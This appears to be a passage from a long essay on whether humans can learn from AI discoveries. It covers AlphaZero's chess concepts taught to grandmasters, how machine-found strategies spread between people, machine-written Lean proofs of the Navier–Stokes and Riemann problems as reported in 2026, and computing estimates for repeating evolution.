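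Human play was already moving in this direction. Researchers compared the moves in 300 years of human games with those a program similar to AlphaGo Zero would choose, and found that they matched more often in more recent games. The machines seem to have sped up a change that people had begun on their own.

### Getting an idea out of AlphaZero

A computer can outplay people without having any new ideas. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue built up an advantage so skilfully, and left Garry Kasparov so little counterplay, that he accused the company of cheating. But early chess programs relied on human knowledge and were superhuman because they could examine far more variations than any person.

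In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examined AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, for new knowledge or new ways of using existing knowledge, beyond extra calculation. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that tries out possible continuations.

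The researchers first collected positions likely to involve advanced ideas. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two versions chose different moves.

For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with others its search had rated worse. They looked for a pattern in the network's activations that was stronger in the preferred continuation. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) after a preferred move and (2, 3, 4) after a rejected one. The sums are 8 and 9, which would rank the rejected move higher, but the second number alone is 5 for the preferred move and 3 for the rejected one, which ranks them correctly.

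In general, the method finds a list of weights *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the list in a rejected one. The dot means that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. In the example, *v* is (0, 1, 0). Many lists of weights may satisfy the condition, so the method chooses one whose weights are as small as possible in total, which tends to make most of them zero. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

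*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports tests of the method on ideas that people already have. As few as ten examples were often enough to find the pattern for a particular type of chess piece. When the researchers strengthened the patterns for familiar strategic themes, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on those themes, so it was probably using the patterns.

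### Filtering for ideas that are new and teachable

Many of the patterns represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each pattern could help a weaker player. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the pattern. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others.

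Students that studied a particular pattern improved much more on it than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students that studied the pattern reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary self-play training. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate patterns.

The researchers then checked whether the remaining patterns were new to humans. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through AlphaZero's network, and measured how many independent dimensions the activations had. In one late layer, the activations had 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The researchers kept a pattern only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed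 27.1% of the remaining patterns.

This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a pattern that fits AlphaZero's games better than human games isn't necessarily new, because people may know about an idea that they rarely use. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

Because of the filtering, we also can't tell from the study how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters saw only ideas that another chess program had already learned. The other 97.6% weren't necessarily beyond human understanding, since many were probably familiar or useless.

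### What four grandmasters learned

The human students were four of the world's best chess players, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each received puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, but was not told what the concepts were. The players first tried to find the best moves unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

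| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

"Correct" means that the player chose AlphaZero's move. Of the 13 concepts tested, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. By the usual formula, the standard error for eight gains, three ties and two losses totaling 11 puzzles must be at least 0.3, though the average gain would still be more than twice that.

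The study had no control group of grandmasters who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from easier puzzles in the second set, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have realised that the answers tended to be odd moves and started looking for them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

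One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to g5, to provoke Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The bishop ended up in the same place, but the advanced pawn left Black's king weaker. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead.

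The grandmaster called the move clever and explained it in ordinary chess terms. The player went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

Another concept involved valuing space and active pieces more than material. The earlier version of the study describes a grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's move because it let Black put a rook on a square where it could protect an extra pawn. AlphaZero rated the rook badly placed there. The grandmaster knew about space, active pieces and extra pawns, but weighed them differently than AlphaZero did.

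Schut and colleagues suspect that people differ from AlphaZero mainly because people learn rules of thumb. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and protect the king, and such rules may influence which ideas even experts consider. AlphaZero never learned them. If Schut and colleagues are right, much of AlphaZero's unfamiliar play comes from using familiar ideas in unfamiliar circumstances, which makes that play only mildly alien.

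### When a machine's strategy survives without the machine

Grandmasters are unusual students, and a strategy one person learns can easily die out. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary people would pass on a machine's discovery.

In one experiment, 1,155 paid participants played a game on networks of 12 points joined by links. Each link was worth between −50 and 400 points, and a player made ten moves. The links worth 400 could be reached only by accepting at least three losses. A cautious player could score at most 2,000, by taking 200 points on every move. A player who lost 50 points three times and then gained 400 seven times would score 2,650.

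The participants were divided into 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three players in the first generation were machines that had learned the better strategy by trial and error. Later players each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same networks themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

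None of the 195 people in the first generation found the better strategy. In the groups without machines, only one person out of 600 ever found it, and four others learned it from that person. In the groups that began with machines, people in the second generation always learned it, and it survived to the end in nine of the 15 groups and died out in the other six. In the last generation, three generations after anyone could have watched a machine, people in the groups that began with machines still scored about 229 points more on average than people in the all-human groups.

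Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will spread if it meets three conditions:

- People are unlikely to find it themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
- They can see that it works better.

A computer simulation supported these conditions. Machines gave a lasting benefit when simulated people copied the best performer, but not when they copied someone at random. The benefit was also limited to strategies that were hard to discover but not too hard to pass on.

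The experiment is good evidence that a machine's strategy can persist, but it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The researchers adjusted the game after pilot experiments. In some versions, people found the best strategy without help. In others, it required a sequence of moves too long and precise for them to learn or pass on. The final strategy was also very easy to describe, so the experiment didn't test whether people can pass on ideas they can't put into words.

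### Using a strategy and knowing why it works

In this game, a player could copy someone who took early losses, without noticing any general rule. They could also work out the rule and write it down. To explain why the rule worked, they would need to know that the points had hidden levels and that only the highest level gave access to the most valuable links.

In the groups that began with machines, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation wrote down the rule about accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the all-human groups. The next generation did not see these notes, so people who stated the rule must have worked it out from watching and playing. Some of those who didn't state it never learned the strategy, so we can't tell how many people used the strategy without being able to describe it.

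Some of the grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, perhaps because they trusted their old habits more.

The grandmasters could also explain individual moves better than anybody could explain the concepts behind them. Schut and colleagues accept that it isn't clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. They describe one concept roughly as moving pieces dynamically across the whole board, but warn that such labels oversimplify. The concepts may be hard to explain because they can't be put into human terms, or because the method treats a mixture of several ordinary concepts as one.

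Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) likewise says it is hard to judge how complete the grandmasters' understanding was. Been Kim, one of the chess study's researchers, had become disillusioned with attempts to explain whole networks. She hoped instead to teach people at least some of what a network had learned, and chose ideas just beyond what the students could work out alone.

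### Where there is no score

According to 72news.ru, Kim concedes that chess puzzles have no obvious equivalent in science, and that scientists are unlikely to be satisfied with a method they can't explain to colleagues. Reliably finding the winning move gives a chess player most of what they want, but a physicist would also want to know why the method worked, as Krenn's group did when it studied the computer's optical design.

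Even a clear measure of success doesn't guarantee that people will learn from a program. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. Its predictions are far better than people's, but they haven't yet given people new intuitions about proteins, as AlphaGo did about Go.

Without a score, people may not know which machine to learn from. Suppose an AI system recommended an unfamiliar way to run a country's schools. The results might take 20 years to appear, and many other things would change in the meantime. People could reject a good idea because it looked strange, or adopt a bad one because the system had been right about something else.

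A computer can check whether every step of a machine-made mathematical proof is valid, but no equivalent of an Elo rating measures how much a mathematician has learned from reading it.

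## Machine-made mathematical proofs that no one has yet understood

People and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies announced proofs of several famous conjectures. Lean checks convinced many mathematicians that some of these proofs were correct before anybody could explain how they worked.

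### What a Lean check establishes

Proof assistants such as Lean treat a proof as a kind of program, as The Indian Express explains. For example, you can prove that a number is even by giving its half as a whole number, so 3 proves that 6 is even and 5 proves that 10 is. A proof that the sum of any two even numbers is even is then a program that takes their halves and returns half of the sum. It can do this by adding the halves, since 3 + 5 is 8, which is half of 16. The program also has to include the reason this always works, which is that 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*).

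A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if fixed logical rules allow it. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. People writing a proof can also skip a step by writing "sorry", or add an assumption, so a careful check includes a list of everything the theorem depends on.

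The kernel doesn't check whether a proof is a good explanation. It would still accept the proof about even numbers if it began with 500 pages of irrelevant algebra. Mathematicians can therefore use a passed check to establish that a theorem is true, but they have to study the proof to find out why.

People also have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Lean can't confirm that the claim at the top of a file matches the famous problem, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out. For example, it's easy to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes if the file mistakenly defines "prime" as any whole number.

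### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Mathematicians have argued about computer proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour.

If some maps needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. It couldn't contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and then put the country back in a colour its neighbours didn't use. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used more than 1,000 hours of computer time to show that none of them could occur in it either.

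Anyone can follow the strategy, and each case is a routine calculation, but there are too many cases for a person to take in, which makes the proof unsurveyable. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and his colleagues checked a version of it in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The check made mathematicians more confident in the theorem but didn't give them a shorter explanation of why it is true.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with huge computer calculations. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. According to The Indian Express, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* studied the proof for years and still couldn't certify all of it. Hales therefore set out to have a computer check it, which took about 20 person-years of work and 500,000 lines of code.

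In both cases people devised the strategy and used computers to work through the details. AI systems devised much of the strategy in the proofs of autumn 2026, so there may be no human author who can explain the idea.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, treating a fluid as continuous rather than as a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each.

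OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, reports a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex, which spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. Some terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth as the speed grows. The official problem allows an outside force in a solution of this type.

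About 10,000 AI agents at a time worked on finding the proof. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and another model took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version. OpenAI's staff influenced the search by giving groups of agents different versions of the problem and using another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.

The vortex is easy to picture, but mathematicians were still trying to follow the details of the proof in late October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The proof is therefore best described as unexplained rather than a complete mystery. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved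 math’s most famous problem*.

### When the checked proof is not the published one

OpenAI released the Lean code along with a paper for people to read. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that checking the code does not also check the paper.

In their first example, which uses school-level algebra, somebody wants to prove that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and wrongly factorises it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was valid, but the argument the user wanted to check was still wrong.

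Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One step of the paper bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on) using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorems require *m* + 5, which makes them slightly weaker. In another step, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

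These mismatches don't show that the paper is wrong, and the researchers explicitly make no claim about that. According to the Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. Somebody still has to check the paper in the traditional way, and a mathematician who understood it would not necessarily know how the verified proof works.

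Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because the task is even harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to fully general methods, so people can still compare one paper with one set of Lean files, as the three researchers did. *Unit* (2026) suggests making such comparisons easier by giving each concept and step in the text its own named counterpart in the code, though this would not guarantee a match either.

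### The October manuscripts and a withheld proof

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 AI-generated manuscripts. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. According to The Indian Express, 300 of the main results in the remaining 719 (about 42%) had been formalised in Lean. A specialist who spent a week on each manuscript would need almost 14 years to read them all. But mathematicians can divide the reading among themselves, so the size of the collection doesn't make any particular proof impossible for a person to read through and check.

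One of OpenAI's results from that day, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is on its way to being explained. The hypothesis is a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof came with a 199-page explanation. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the proof uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together.

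Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, told the Financial Times about a proof by OpenAI that spared him a number of technical difficulties in his own work. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет* identifies the result as a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem about what features of geometric shapes can be described by equations. According to Vedomosti, Kim was glad to have the problem solved but didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

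Kim can't know what every other mathematician has understood, but he works in the area and has good reason to look for an explanation, so his doubt is decent evidence that one wasn't easy to find. Mathematicians often use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, but normally they can trust that some specialist has read the proof and could answer questions about it. Kim may have had nobody to ask, and Life.ru reported that the proof still needed checking. If it turns out to be wrong, any work that depends on it will need repair.

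Outsiders can't classify OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof because they haven't seen it. Yang–Mills theory underlies much of particle physics, and another Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether it has a sound mathematical basis and a property called a mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists, which is only part of the problem. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The proof might well be readable despite its length, since specialists sometimes work through very long proofs.

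### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Roughly speaking, the hypothesis implies that this error never gets much bigger than the square root of the number you count up to, which here is 1,000. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, every point where this function equals zero lies on a single line, called the critical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

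On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released only Lean code. He admitted that he had not mastered much of the mathematics around the argument. He also said that his account of some parts Claude had worked out paraphrased a machine-written summary and might make no sense.

Many people then checked the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, compiled without errors. The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof. On 21 November, the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main library of mathematics, and the non-profit that develops Lean said in a joint statement that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The checks also confirmed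 that the theorem matched the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the result, told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

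Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had written a 900-page draft without AI. Masullo presumably understands his argument, but other mathematicians were still checking whether it was correct. They already knew that Alpöge's proof was correct but did not yet understand it.

The original code was too long for a person to check. Reading it at one line per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. But its length is poor evidence of how hard the argument is. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and suggests that much of it may prove unnecessary. He also says that his widely reported claim of a written version of more than 250,000 pages was a joke.

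Anthropic had earlier used Claude to write a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Specialists have understood a proof of that theorem since the 1990s. Machine-written Lean can therefore be very long even when the mathematics in it is well understood.

### How far simplification has got

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The compact version proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. At one line per second, a person could read it in about 21 hours, though understanding it would take much longer. The extreme length was therefore specific to the first version, and people may be able to survey the argument itself.

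People have also begun to describe the ideas in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge traces the argument back to a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler relative of the problem. To count the solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that had a repeated zero at every solution. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if every solution is a zero repeated ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

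Mathematicians use derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the derivative. Alpöge's substitute was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain's length should grow in proportion to the square root of the range of numbers. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about 1,000 steps. Alpöge expected this idea to astonish other mathematicians.

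Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes another central idea of the proof, constructing objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. In a simple case, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be zero. The proof applies the same reasoning to far more complicated objects to limit how large certain sums over primes can get.

The remaining steps are easier to follow. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, explains that a zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with this limit. The zeros are arranged symmetrically, so there can't be any to the left either.

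As of 2 December 2026, the hard middle part of the proof still lacked a complete explanation, although the gap was getting smaller. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems, reduces the argument to thirteen statements in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. Two other written versions run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and Root.cz reports that no independent person has fully reviewed either. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a short derivation but leaves out one crucial arithmetic bound.

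Mathematicians have got further in understanding a result from August. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, raised the proportion of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from slightly more than 5/12 to slightly more than 2/3. According to Anthropic, this was a by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ye later found a new proof based on two older papers by human mathematicians, and asked whether people could have combined them to get the result 26 years before Claude did (*Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, 2026).

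In this case, a machine's discovery turned out to be close to what people already knew. But Ye's task was easier because Ye knew the answer and could look for a route to it, and we can't conclude from one example that most machine-made proofs will turn out this way.

### What would show that a proof is untranslatable

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) warns that AI systems might produce theories that make accurate predictions but rest on concepts beyond the reach of human science. A proof based on such concepts would be a worse problem than a long or badly written one, because it could not be translated into terms humans understand.

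None of the autumn proofs is known to be like this. The illustrated guide describes the Riemann proof in terms that specialists already use, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. Ana Caraiani, the Imperial College professor who supervises Kim, considers the proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people built. Vedomosti reports that she still thinks it is important to know why an answer is correct.

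Her argument is good evidence that the ingredients are translatable, but weaker evidence that people will understand how they fit together, since a recipe with 10,000 familiar ingredients could still be impossible to follow. Keating's first impression was that the proof used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof, and James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too soon to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough.

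If an AI system invents a new concept for a Lean proof, it has to define the concept using ones that Lean already has. But people could have the full definition and still not see the point of the concept. Suppose a system defined a property of numbers called "grey" in 3,000 lines of code. Anyone could run the code to find out whether 91 was grey, but they might have no idea why a mathematician should care.

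To show that such a concept was untranslatable, researchers would first need to show that it was useful. They could forbid AI systems from using it and see whether the proofs became much longer, and check whether it helped prove theorems in other areas. They would then need evidence that specialists who had studied it for years, with the best available explanations, still couldn't predict where it would help or use it to prove anything new.

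Even this would not be conclusive. Many European mathematicians dismissed negative numbers as absurd for centuries, and children now learn them at school.

Guides written by AI systems are a weak test, because they tend to use familiar terms whether or not those terms fit. It would be more convincing if mathematicians used the ideas from the Riemann proof to solve a different problem by hand.

People could also fully understand a proof without knowing how the AI system found it. Someone could follow every consequence of Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain without knowing why Claude made it. If Claude searched using a concept that humans lack, that concept might not appear in the finished proof.

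### Whether faster solutions help mathematics

Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thinks AI companies are pursuing the wrong goal. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he said further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" was now harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people explore an area but are not the reason for going there. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach people more than the final solution. If an AI system solves a problem too quickly, people may never try the other approaches.

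This argument applies even to proofs that are easy to understand, since a clear two-page proof could also stop people from exploring alternatives. In September, 25 mathematicians, including Fields medallists, made a related complaint in an open letter. According to AiF's *Математики оказались в сложном положении из-за ИИ*, they argued that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding, and that AI companies have different aims.

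Others are happier to give up some understanding in return for an answer. Marcus du Sautoy told the Financial Times that AI had helped him solve a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer. Kim also got a practical benefit from a proof he couldn't explain.

Within two weeks of the Riemann proof, several people were looking for shorter and clearer arguments. This is some evidence against Tao's worry, because it shows that a solved problem can still attract exploration. But the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few of the 719 manuscripts will get nearly as much attention. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, objects to expecting researchers to check a deluge of unverified proofs without pay. Some of these proofs may stay unexplained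 for years because nobody has time to read them.

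## How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

To judge the evolutionary argument, we need to know how much computing a search on the scale of biological evolution would take and whether evolution's success was typical or a fluke.

### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first exclude the parts of evolution that engineers could skip. Computers run on electricity, so engineers would not need to evolve the molecules that supply cells with energy, although much of evolution may have gone into producing them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count only the time since nervous systems appeared, which is less than a billion years.

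They also count neurons rather than animals, because a large brain takes more computing to simulate than a small one. An evolutionary search has to score every candidate, and scoring usually takes most of the computing. To score a brain, a program might have to simulate how it develops, learns and behaves.

Shulman and Bostrom start their count of neurons with insects, about 10¹⁹ of which are alive at any time. A fruit fly has about 10⁵ neurons and a honeybee has nearly a million, but most small insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately overestimate by assuming that every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gives 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with less than a ten-millionth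 of the total neurons.

The next factor is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes about 1.2 million, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A coarser model, which treats groups of neurons as units, might take 100 to 1,000 times less than the very simple one. The figure could therefore be from about 1 FLOP to about 10¹⁰.

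The last factor is time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time. This requires 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP per second with the simplest model and about 10⁴⁴ with the most detailed. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so the bottom of their range is about 1,000 times lower than the figure calculated from their own factors.

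When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would become about 10¹⁵ times faster in a century, bringing a successor to the K computer to about 10³¹ FLOP per second. That barely reaches the bottom of the published range and is 1,000 times too slow for the least demanding model above. Extra machines or longer runs could add only a few more factors of ten. These figures support Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of Moore's law would not be enough for a straightforward simulation.

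### A second estimate, and the distance to today's models

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a report on when AI might transform the world. According to Epoch AI, she treated computing as a key bottleneck, so a forecaster can ask when enough of it will be available. She compared several biological yardsticks, which she called anchors. One of the largest, the evolution anchor, is the total computing done by our ancestors' nervous systems.

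Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's reasoning about how much computing evolution involved. Today's 7 billion humans might together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, but for most of evolutionary history our ancestors were tiny. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, a very small worm, and that about 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. She estimated that together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, which works out to 10,000 per worm. Over roughly a billion years, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

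This is a total, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's figures are speeds. Putting both on the same footing shows that the estimates are closer than they look:

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| What they count | 10²⁵ neurons | 10²¹ worm-sized animals |
| FLOP per second for each | 1 to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| FLOP per second for all | 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ (rounded) |
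| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra's figure is about what Shulman and Bostrom would get using the neuron model that takes the least computing to run. The agreement is partly coincidence, since she counted different animals and treated them differently.

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training a single AI model was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Cotra's figure is larger by a factor of

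10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

or about 47.5 doublings. At one doubling every two years, closing the gap would take 95 years. If the computing used to train the largest models kept growing fivefold a year, it would take only about 20. Companies may well have trained larger models since, but this makes little difference. Starting from ten times as much computing would shorten the first figure by about seven years and the second by about a year and a half.

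The 20-year figure depends on companies spending more each year. Computing per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so a company that wants five times as much computing next year has to spend about 3.4 times as much, unless it trains for longer or uses less precise arithmetic. If a training run costs $500 million now, at this rate a run would cost more than $1 trillion within seven years. After 20 years, it would cost over 100,000 times what the world economy now produces in a year. If spending levelled off at $1 trillion, better chips would have to supply the rest of the increase, which would take nearly 60 more years.

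According to the blog Cold Takes, which summarises Cotra's report, milestones as extreme as the evolution anchor will probably become affordable this century. Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion seems to be the opposite because they considered only faster hardware and a range that extends far above Cotra's figure. The blog's forecast also assumes that AI models keep getting larger and more efficient at the rates in her report.

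### Waste, and the cost of a world

Engineers could probably repeat the part of evolution that produced intelligence with much less computing, because evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably be eaten within weeks has little time to benefit from learning. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of evolution also involved other things, such as the endless contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had reliably killed their carriers kept recurring. Engineers could avoid such mutations, score candidates directly on intelligence, and set tests that get gradually harder.

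Shulman and Bostrom can't say how much this would save, but they suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 10 orders on Cotra's figure would still leave about 20,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Saving 25 would leave 10¹⁶ FLOP, which a single Blackwell Ultra chip could do in about two minutes with 32-bit numbers, and faster with less precise ones. That is surely too low, since people have run much larger evolutionary searches without producing a mind. But the same saving on the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would leave about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training took.

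Both estimates also omit the computation needed to simulate an environment for the animals, which evolution didn't need because it tested them in the real world. Sempere raises this objection to Cotra's estimate. Cotra allows 10,000 FLOP per second for each worm's nervous system. If simulating the soil around the worm, with everything it can touch and smell, took 10 million FLOP per second, the total would rise about a thousandfold, to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Simulating every molecule would take vastly more.

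Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a search would need anything so realistic. AI programs already learn in simple artificial settings, such as board games, and an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than a copy of nature. They also consider using robots in the real world, which would avoid the computing needed for simulation. But real robots can't operate a billion times faster than animals, so the search might take millions of years.

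I find their view of environments plausible, but nobody has shown that an environment that takes little computing power to simulate is good enough. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by training on a simulated 64-square board, but that training taught it only chess.

People also solve some problems in ways evolution can't. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that were hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern humans, who can plan ahead and use theories. He treats evolution's effort as an upper bound on how hard a problem is, which would make 10⁴¹ FLOP closer to a maximum than to the amount engineers need. Current AI systems certainly don't require that much computing, because gradient descent is far more efficient than blind variation at adjusting billions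 of weights.

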